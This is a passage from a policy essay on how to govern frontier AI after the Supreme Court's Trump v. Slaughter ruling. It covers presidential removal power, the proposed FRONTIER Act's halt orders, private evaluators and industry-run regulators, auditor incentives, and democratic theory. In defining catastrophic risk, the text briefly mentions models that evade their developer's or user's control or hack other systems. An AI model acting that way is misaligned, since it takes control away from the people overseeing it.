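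### The warnings of Gorsuch and Sotomayor

Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about the powers Congress had already given away. Independent agencies write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and Congress may have given them such broad powers only because it expected presidents not to control them. The President now controls all of those powers. Gorsuch imagines a business that has fallen out with the White House. It might survive an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters, but would have a harder time if the FTC also outlawed one of its trade practices and the SEC made another a crime.

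Congress would struggle to take these powers back. It can give the President a power by a simple majority in each house, but the President can veto a law that removes it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. In a full House of Representatives, that means 218 votes to give the power and 290 to recover it. The same would be true of a new power over AI. Members who create a halt power for a president they trust would also be giving it to later presidents they may not trust. A law that expired unless Congress renewed it would avoid the problem, since the power would end without a bill for the President to veto.

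Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented. She argued that the Constitution values stability and the impartial administration of the law as well as accountability to the President, and that the relative importance of these values depends on the job. The elected branches had weighed them themselves. More than a dozen presidents had accepted agencies like the FTC, and none had vetoed one. In her view, unelected judges overrode a choice that elected officials had made repeatedly.

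Both sides appeal to democracy, but they disagree about whether it allows officials to bind their successors. Roberts thinks that one Congress cannot give away a power that belongs to every later President and, through him, to the voters who chose him. Sotomayor thinks that a Congress and a President who agree to limit themselves are exercising democratic control. The approval game in the previous section depends on her view, because developers in that game build safe models only if the government cannot take back the decision.

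Sotomayor and Roberts also disagree about the founding period. Sotomayor cites the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which bought back government debt and included the Chief Justice and the Vice President, whom the President could not dismiss from those offices. Roberts replies that the other members were mostly cabinet secretaries, whom the President could dismiss at any time, and that the President could have removed the Chief Justice and the Vice President from the commission itself. Roberts has strong evidence that the first Congress thought the President could dismiss department heads, but weaker evidence on whether Congress could ever restrict that power, because the members who debated the Secretary of Foreign Affairs were not considering anything like a modern commission.

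Sotomayor's argument about the practical effects is stronger. She argues that most other safeguards of an agency's independence fail if its members aren't protected from dismissal. Congress limited each party to three of the FTC's five seats and gave members seven-year terms, but the President dismissed both remaining Democrats in March 2025, and the commission now has two members. She names the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies the ruling is likely to change.

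### The exception for the Federal Reserve

But on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the law that protects Federal Reserve governors from dismissal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains that Cook, whose term runs until 2038, kept her seat because the President had not given her enough notice or a chance to answer the fraud allegation. The protection is therefore partly procedural, and a president who followed the right steps might still remove a governor.

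The Court based the exception on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816. Both influenced the money supply, and private shareholders chose all of the First Bank's directors and most of the Second's. The majority in *Cook* reasoned that the founders knew how much damage even a suspicion of political interference with money could do, and that the Fed continues the tradition of those banks.

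A new AI agency would have difficulty claiming the same exception. Its lawyers could argue that the *Cook* majority did not want the tradition "trapped in amber", and that suspicion of political favouritism could also do great harm in AI. Sotomayor makes a similar point when she asks why the founders' reasoning should protect only agencies that influence monetary policy. But she was writing in dissent. The majority asked whether an institution had a predecessor in the early republic, and no early Congress licensed a dangerous technology through a body outside the President's control. An agency that ordered companies to withdraw products would also look much more like the FTC than a bank.

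Congress might try to get around this by giving the job to the Fed, which already supervises banks and can seek fines. That would put the exception at risk. *For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies Are Unconstitutional* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Jones Day, notes that several justices questioned how much executive power the Fed may hold while the President cannot dismiss its governors at will. An AI licensing office inside the Fed would give opponents a good reason to ask the Court to settle that question.

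Specialised courts may be a better prospect. Roberts expressly left open whether Congress can protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the government. Congress could let the Commerce Department apply for a halt order and have a tribunal of technically trained judges with fixed terms decide whether to grant it. The tribunal could refuse unjustified halts, but the President would still control whether the department applied for justified ones.

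### How much the ruling changes

One can reasonably argue that the ruling changes little. Presidents already chose the chairs of most commissions and influenced their budgets, and Sotomayor herself says that the FTC's priorities shifted with each recent administration. President Trump had dismissed dozens of protected officials before the Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Agencies must still follow the same rulemaking procedures, and companies can still sue them. The ruling has almost no immediate effect on frontier AI, because no American body with power over it was led by officials with removal protection.

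The argument is weaker as a prediction. A commissioner who knows that the President can dismiss her may work out what he wants and do it, so he may never need to dismiss her. The ruling may also affect people below the commissioners. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers and civil servants, and at argument the government did not deny that its reasoning extended to lower-ranking officers and perhaps to career staff. Gorsuch notes that the administration has already removed the usual job protections from tens of thousands of additional posts. If that continued, an AI testing body's scientists could lose their job security along with its director.

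The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, suggests protecting agencies with general procedural rules, since the Court has never objected to them. Congress could set a quorum, so that an agency cannot act with too few members, or require a supermajority for each decision. For example, a five-member AI commission might have three members from the President's party and need four votes to issue any order. Those three could not punish a company the President dislikes unless one of the other two agreed. If he dismissed those two, the remaining three could not issue any orders until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

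How well this works depends on what happens when the commission does nothing. If developers may release models unless the commission stops them, a president who wants no halts can get his way by dismissing two members. The rule would then protect companies from spiteful orders but not protect the public from neglect. If developers need approval before each release, a commission without enough members blocks every new model. A president who wants American companies to keep their lead would then have strong reasons both to fill the seats and to ask Congress to scrap the rule. The Merit Systems Protection Board went years without a quorum, and it is hard to imagine any government accepting a similar freeze on new AI models.

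Quorum rules also shift power to the Senate, which could stop the commission from acting by refusing to confirm anyone. Roberts might take that as support for his complaint that agencies insulated from the President tend to become more obedient to Congress. Nobody knows whether the Court would accept a supermajority rule that Congress had plainly designed to replace commissioners' protection from dismissal.

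### One president as the public's channel

People who accept that voters should control AI policy can still object that electing a president gives them little control over it. Americans choose a president every four years on the economy, immigration, war and much else, and they can't vote separately on whether he was right to stop a model. The Constitution also bars a president from winning a third election, so the last link in Madison's chain, the president's dependence on voters, weakens in a second term. President Trump will not face voters again over his administration's handling of Fable 5. His party will, and defenders of the ruling can add that commissioners protected from removal are not elected.

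Congress has 535 voting members and gives the public many more points of contact, but it can't easily supervise individual decisions. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote. To reverse a halt order, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the President could veto, or use its control of the budget.

Roberts's argument also depends on the public being able to see who decided and why. When Howard Lutnick gave no reasons in his June letter to Anthropic, voters knew which official to blame but had little basis for judging whether he deserved it. Published reasons are at least as necessary under elected control as they are for an independent agency.

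The ruling binds only the US federal government. Britain has a similar chain by convention, called ministerial responsibility. Officials act in the name of a minister, the minister must explain their decisions to Parliament, and the House of Commons can bring down the government at any time with a vote of no confidence. This gives the public more control than the American system does because elected opponents regularly question ministers. But Parliament can also put decisions outside ministers' control by passing an ordinary law, as it did in 1998 when it gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates.

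British experience supports both sides. In 1995, after prisoners escaped from Parkhurst prison, the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, dismissed Derek Lewis, the head of the Prison Service, which ran as a partly autonomous agency. Howard said he was responsible for policy and Lewis for operations. Each man could therefore blame the other, which is the problem Hamilton described. Yet ordinary ministerial control did not make Howard resign. In January 2025 the government pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, a formally independent regulator, and replaced him on an interim basis with a former head of Amazon's British business. An agency whose independence rests on ordinary statute and custom may lose it when a government wants faster growth.

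### Who could halt a model under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for a halt power follows the logic of *Slaughter*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. The President appoints the Secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss him at will. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force also answers to the President, but it has no power to halt AI work.

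The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evading its developer's or user's control. "Imminent" means present or impending. The Secretary could therefore act against a model that was about to help someone attack a power grid, but probably not against one that made a disaster more likely some years from now. In the approval game, politicians had the most reason to tolerate distant risks.

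The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. He must warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing that there is no time. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide, with the burden of justifying the order. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep restrictions in place after that, the Secretary must issue a final order based on written findings. That order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only by making new findings. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

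No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington could review final orders and set them aside if they were arbitrary or unlawful, but a lawsuit would not automatically suspend an order. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended under one provisional order, before any ordinary appeal. Anthropic would have received reasons, a description of any fix that would satisfy the government, and a hearing if it asked for one. The public might have received none of these, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, though he would have to send both to committees of Congress within three days.

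The bill also tries to prevent a repeat of the June directive. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But the limit covers only that reason. An administration could say it was limiting exports because it feared foreign military use, not an imminent catastrophe, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

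| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Court review | Who can dismiss the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order (proposed) | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary judgement of imminent catastrophic risk | None before a final order, except constitutional claims | The President, at will |
| FRONTIER Act, final order (proposed) | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, repeated every 90 days | Federal court in Washington, if arbitrary or unlawful | The President, at will |
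| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Department of Commerce | No published standard for AI models | Very limited, because export law exempts most decisions from ordinary review | The President, at will |
| EU AI Act, restriction or recall | European Commission | The Commission judges it necessary and appropriate | EU courts | The European Parliament, by censuring the whole Commission |

The safeguards in the FRONTIER Act mostly protect developers from a Secretary who halts too much. The Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, and must lift it once the risk has passed. A developer can challenge a halt, but nobody can challenge a failure to halt. Defenders of elected control can answer that voters will punish the president for a disaster the Secretary could have prevented, but that gives the administration little reason to act on harm that would arrive after it leaves office.

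The *Slaughter* ruling does not bind the American states, so California or New York could give a board of experts with protected terms the power to approve models. Section 9 of the bill would prevent this by barring states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reports, and by counting certification or approval before release as part of auditing. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

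The bill also gives elected officials less control than its halt power suggests. Licensed private evaluators would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Defenders of elected control consider this the most political judgement of all, yet the bill would have private evaluators make it first. The Secretary would step in only if the evaluators or his own staff saw a catastrophe coming.

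## The case for licensed private evaluators and industry-run regulators

Under the FRONTIER Act, private evaluators would judge a frontier model before any official did. Many supporters of such evaluators agree that elected officials should decide what happens next, but don't want them to control the tests. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI. His *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* (2026), published days after the *Slaughter* ruling, makes this case. He separates the technical job of measuring what a system can do from the political job of deciding how safe is safe enough and whom to fine or halt. In his view, protection from dismissal never kept politics out of regulation, because a commissioner who defied a president always had something to lose. He would leave the political choices to elected government and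 "insulate the facts instead".

Governments sometimes punish people for reporting unwelcome measurements. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, hours after her bureau reported weak hiring, and he claimed without evidence that she had rigged the figures. He could not have dismissed the head of a private firm that reported the same thing, but he could have ignored the firm's report or, if it needed a government licence, taken the licence away. Advocates of private evaluation have proposed several institutions for AI, which differ in how much room they leave officials to ignore or punish evaluators.

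### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed that companies buy their regulation from private firms. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was then advising OpenAI, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators develop their own ways of achieving it and apply for a licence by showing that their methods work. The government requires every carmaker to hire a licensed regulator, which can write rules for its clients, monitor them and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. The government keeps checking the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

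Each carmaker pays its regulator and can leave for a cheaper one. Hadfield and Clark expect the licence to hold the standard constant, so that regulators compete on cost rather than leniency and invest in better tools. For example, a regulator might collect driving data from its clients' cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour before it causes a crash. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would ever have much incentive to invent such tools.

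The scheme depends on the government being able to measure outcomes, and catastrophes, unlike crashes, are too rare to count. Suppose the clients of a careless private regulator run a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and the clients of a careful one run a 0.1% risk. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in five years is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, for the careless regulator and about 99.5% for the careful one. The government would most likely see two clean records and be unable to tell which licence to revoke. It would have to judge the regulators by the quality of their tests, which requires the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

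Hadfield and Clark admit that the market could fail in other ways. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they can't support several competing regulators, and frontier AI has almost that few developers. A regulator might win business by helping its clients cheat, and a government might fail to supervise it. Credit rating agencies misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, when the law shielded them from liability and no government body formally oversaw them. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had badly underfunded its oversight of the work it left to the manufacturer.

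### Independent verification organisations

Freedman would give private evaluators less power. Congress, or an agency writing rules, would set the risk thresholds. CAISI would develop and validate tests and publish its findings. Accredited private testers, called independent verification organisations, would examine the models and report to CAISI, and would lose their accreditation if they stopped being independent. They could not fine or halt anyone, which Freedman thinks answers the objection that private bodies would be exercising government power.

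Freedman does not explain who would pay the testers or who would decide that one had lost its independence. The Great American AI Act draft, which he cites in support, would have CAISI license them, so a president, acting through the Secretary of Commerce, could still influence which testers kept their licences. He also relies on CAISI to publish its findings, which it has stopped doing. His main protection is that many people would hold the results. If a dozen testers, several states and the public all had the same findings, no single office could suppress them.

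In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026), Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that private evaluators could replace some of the protection from political control that the Court removed. He points out that advocates used to defend them mainly as faster than government and better able to pay for talent, and adds that after *Slaughter* they would also give politicians fewer opportunities to interfere. Politicians can direct an agency every day, but they would deal with a private evaluator only when they granted or reviewed its licence. The law could make licences last for years and require a formal process to end one, so nobody could dismiss an evaluator "by letter on a Friday evening", which is how Anthropic received its June directive.

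Wilf-Townsend also wants someone who can contradict the government in public. In June, an evaluator with access to Fable 5 could have offered a third opinion besides the government's and Anthropic's. His argument also applies when the government is too lenient. If a few developers become national champions, a president may be tempted to go easy on a favourite, and an evaluator with a long contract might still report that company's failures. He does not want evaluators to be completely independent, since he thinks the public should control the industry through government. He warns that a badly built private regime could easily be worse than a well-designed agency.

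### A FINRA for frontier AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices more than 3,000 American securities dealers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private nonprofit that writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Dealers have to join, and their fees fund it. The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, proposed an industry-run regulator for AI in April 2026 in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas 2026). He argued that competition prevents AI companies from being careful. His example was Anthropic, which had just dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while its competitors raced ahead. Thomas wanted the industry to write binding rules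 for all of its members under government oversight, so that no company would lose ground by following them.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, July 2026) sets out a detailed proposal for an industry-run regulator. Any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but would get no vote. The regulator's technical staff would draft rules, which would need approval from its board and then from a federal supervisor. If the regulator ignored a request for a rule, the supervisor could write its own. Developers would have to pass safety evaluations before deploying a model, even internally. A company could appeal a decision to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

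Providers of computing power would fund the organisation through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, so it would not depend on any one developer. Thomas thinks it would need to pay good engineers about $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn.

Thomas concedes that after *Slaughter* the President can control any federal supervisor, so he relies on the board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. An independent candidate would need separate majorities of the industry members and the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

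Thomas's proposal would protect board members better than the rules for a similar body do. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, is also a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its members. In 2021 the SEC removed the board's chair after a change of president, and in 2025 another chair resigned at the SEC's request after another change of president. Under Thomas's proposal, the supervisor would still approve the organisation's budget and rules, and could punish it for failing to enforce the rules.

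Google endorsed the idea in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published on 25 June 2026. It proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) that industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. The board would include both independent directors and company representatives, but Google did not say which group should have the majority.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that developers voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya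 Nadella all praised the plan.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and the President had not yet seen it. Officials were hurrying to give the industry more certainty after a strong new Chinese model set off a sell-off in AI-related shares. The presidential adviser David Sacks responded to the same model by complaining that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI.

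By mid-September Bessent was warning a House committee that the government "can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, and calling for more open models. At the end of the month the White House announced a voluntary accord instead of a regulator. Bessent's worry applies to Thomas's design, in which firms that deploy open models would answer to the supervisor and have no say in the organisation's rules.

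The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws a different objection from FINRA's history. Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" in the hope of never using it. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and rewrite the exchanges' rules. Cato expects the government to gain similar power over an industry-run AI regulator, whose decisions could cost a company billions of dollars.

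The Constitution also limits how much power private regulators can have. Congress may let private bodies help regulate, but courts expect public officials to keep the final say, especially when a private body can force others to obey. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would probably face the same limit. Courts may strike down such a regulator if the government doesn't supervise it closely, but close supervision takes away the speed and independence that justified it.

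Cato would rather divide testing among several specialised private evaluators, each checking for particular dangers and supervised by an agency that already knows the field. A cybersecurity evaluator, for instance, might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The government would keep the power to suspend a model or exclude a company, or those decisions would take effect only after a prompt public review. This resembles Freedman's plan with more supervisors. It would probably survive a court challenge more easily than Thomas's, because the private evaluators would have so little power.

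### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much depends on an evaluator's incentives (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

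The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They left about half under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors left, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were making them up to suit the client. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to pass a plant that had broken the limit. The plants they inspected also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread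 between plants.

If 7% of plants failed their audits and 59% should have, the old auditors caught at most about one violator in eight. A regulator in the approval game had to catch more than a quarter, so the developer would have kept building unsafe models under auditors this lax.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether random assignment, the common pool or the repeat measurements mattered most. Technicians also know how to measure particulates in a chimney, and a second reading can expose a false one. No one has an equally reliable way to measure whether an AI model might evade its developer's control, so an honest evaluator could get it wrong and a dishonest one would be harder to catch.

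### The companies' frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came first, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) followed eight days later. All three companies want outsiders to check frontier developers, but they disagree about what should happen when a check finds problems.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
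|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | CAISI before release; private auditors yearly | At least one independent evaluator, regularly | Private auditors yearly, overseen by the FARO |
| Who could block a release | Nobody; CAISI only recommends changes | A government agency, possibly only through a court | No stated power at first |
| What the public sees | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | The evaluator's own review of the developer's risk report | The developer's safety framework; audit reports stay confidential |
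| State laws on the same risks | Congress should override them | Congress should override them only with an equally strong federal law | The federal government should take the lead on national security |

Only Anthropic's plan deals directly with the Gujarat problem. The company suggests, as options rather than requirements, paying evaluators from a common fund, having agencies rate them, and assigning the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. OpenAI would have each developer "retain" its own auditor, though CAISI would certify the assessors who carry out separate technical reviews. Google would have the laboratories contract with their auditors and let a company respond to the findings before the auditor completed the report. Walker (2026) called the audits "voluntary" in the paper's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

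OpenAI's plan also sets a deadline for CAISI's testing. If CAISI misses it, even for lack of staff, the developer may release the model without penalty. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that the requirement would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI could test models on time. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) adds that the yearly audits would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, not whether it had withheld too much from its public reports. Google's first audits would have a similar weakness. She suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private profession, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

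Anthropic's published framework is more cautious about blocking a model's release than its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting an agency like the FAA that could block models from its first day. The framework offers governments a range of options and allows them to begin with a lighter one.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, argues in *Scaling Laws* that auditors should examine whole companies rather than single models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Anthropic's plan would go partway towards this by having evaluators review a company's overall risk report, including the danger from models the company uses only internally.

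### State audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Wilf-Townsend describes its law as the first to require frontier developers to have their safety practices independently audited every year. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Developers must describe any use of outside assessors but don't have to hire one.

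Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme in which the state approves independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. Virginia has also passed a bill establishing independent verification, according to Freedman. These laws could show whether private evaluators do honest work, but perhaps not for long, since both the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's plan would override state audit requirements for frontier developers.

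The White House accord of 29 September is weaker than the Illinois law because companies can abandon it at any time. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company signed the one-page accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and oversight by a board committee. The President called this "self-policing". In December the companies set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, CNA reported.

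Each company will hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, and the published commitments include no common fund or repeat tests. The accord might still help, because an auditor inside a company can find problems that outsiders would miss. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Until it does, a company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could replace the auditor without breaking any law.

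### What would make a government honour the result

Even if the evaluators are honest and competent, a government could still halt a model they found safe or ignore one they found dangerous. Something close to the first case happened in June. Wilf-Townsend recounts that within days of the directive to Anthropic, a large group of cybersecurity experts argued that the government had acted without a compelling reason. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until the end of the month anyway. Licensed evaluators would have carried more authority than volunteers, but Freedman's plan would not have required Lutnick to wait for their report or to follow it.

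Under one of Anthropic's options, Congress could let an agency act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not rely on its own view of the danger, and it might have to persuade a court before imposing a penalty. A judge could then compare the government's claims with the evaluator's report. But a president might use a different law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. Congress would have to block the use of other laws too, and courts would be reluctant to second-guess a claim about national security.

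Making a government act on a warning is harder. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution sued to make the FDA enforce its rules against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court refused, holding that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A government that wanted its companies to stay ahead of China could therefore decline to act on an alarming report.

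The results in Gujarat point to the same problem. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish, cut pollution the most. Honest audits seem to have worked there because owners expected somebody to act on them.

Hassabis's later stage would deal with this by changing what happens when officials do nothing. Models would have to pass the tests before release, so a failed model would stay off the market until someone with legal authority overruled the result. Officials would have to do that openly and take the blame if the model caused a disaster. But the more firmly the test results bind the government, the less plausible it is that the evaluators only measure. A private body whose tests decided which models Americans could use would have much of the coercive power that Freedman wants to leave with government, and Cato's constitutional objection would apply in full.

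A published warning could also influence the company directly. A developer that released a model after an evaluator had called it dangerous would be in a weak position if victims sued. Insurers and large customers might avoid the developer even if the government did not object. These effects depend on evaluators publishing their findings, which Anthropic proposes and Google does not, and on companies remaining liable for harm. Some proposals would limit that liability for companies that agree to an audit.

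## The case that government by experts is not government by the people

Advocates of licensed evaluators want experts to measure how dangerous a model is and elected officials to decide how much danger to accept. Some democratic theorists doubt that anyone can divide the work so neatly, and they object strongly to letting experts do both jobs. They reject what Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, calls "the epistocratic claim", the idea that people who know more are entitled to rule people who know less. A doctor may know better than a patient which operation would work, but few people think this entitles the doctor to operate without consent.

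### Dahl and the nuclear guardians

The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl asked in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) whether citizens should leave control of a technology that could kill most of them to the people who understand it. In a 1953 essay, excerpted on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), he had already called it "scarcely debatable" that democratic processes worked badly for atomic energy policy.

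Dahl used the word guardianship for government by a small group whose superior knowledge and virtue supposedly entitle it to rule. Plato wanted philosophers to govern this way, and Lenin claimed a similar right for the Communist Party. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, Dahl (1985) argued that the case for guardianship fails even for nuclear weapons, where it seems strongest because the subject is so technical and mistakes are so dangerous.

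Dahl's main reason is that nuclear strategy depends on moral questions. Someone has to decide whether to threaten a war that would be monstrous to fight, which targets to aim at, whether to retaliate after losing one's own cities, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Physicists and generals have no special training in these questions, and he suspected that working on such weapons every day might even dull their moral sense.

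He also doubted that specialists' technical judgement is as good as it looks. Experts know one field well and must guess about the others, and their forecasts often depend on untested assumptions. When the United States put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the American centre that warned of missile attacks had no reliable emergency power supply.

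Even perfect forecasts would not settle what to do. Dahl imagined one strategy that would probably prevent nuclear war forever but would kill almost every American if it failed, and another that was much more likely to fail but would kill about a quarter of Americans if it did. Expertise cannot determine which to prefer. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same outcomes differently, most chose the gamble, and this shift was as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones.

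This argument applies to an AI agency with little change, but another part of Dahl's case does not. He was attacking rulers who hold power permanently, so that the people can recover it only by revolution. He distinguished this from delegated authority, which officials can abuse but the people can take back. Legislators only delegate power to an independent agency, so they can take it back, though the agency's insulation makes that hard. The features that make its threats believable in the approval game also move it some way towards guardianship.

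Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's premise, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. Even if he is right, we would still need a way to find those people. An AI agency would choose its staff by civil service exams and scientific careers, which don't select for moral wisdom.

### Blind deference

In her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects instead to blind deference, which means obeying someone's decisions without any reason to think one would have made the same decisions after considering the relevant information. She accepts that citizens must delegate, and she doesn't expect them to understand everything done in their name.

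Lafont (2020), replying to her critics in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes this "politically blind" deference from ignorance. A citizen who knows nothing about epidemiology can defer to a health agency without being politically blind if she has some reason to think the agency shares her priorities. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin is politically blind however much he knows about the issues.

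*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* defends expert agencies on the common ground that deferring to technical experts isn't blind, because their greater knowledge is a good reason to defer. Lafont would agree that this is a reason to trust their facts. But an expert can be right about every fact and still care about different things from the people who must live with the decision. A citizen who thinks any risk of mass death is intolerable has no reason to expect protection from an evaluator who disagrees with her, however brilliant.

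Lafont also denies that the power to take a decision back is enough for democracy. Citizens who handed all political decisions to a dictator would not live in a democracy, she argues, just because they could change their minds later.

But her test is easier to pass than this example suggests. She rules out only cases where citizens have no reason to expect agreement, and says that even a weak reason keeps deference from being blind. An AI agency would probably pass if Congress specified its aims, elected officials chose its leaders, and it published the reasons for its decisions. It would be more likely to fail if its statute told it to keep AI "safe" and left it to decide what that meant.

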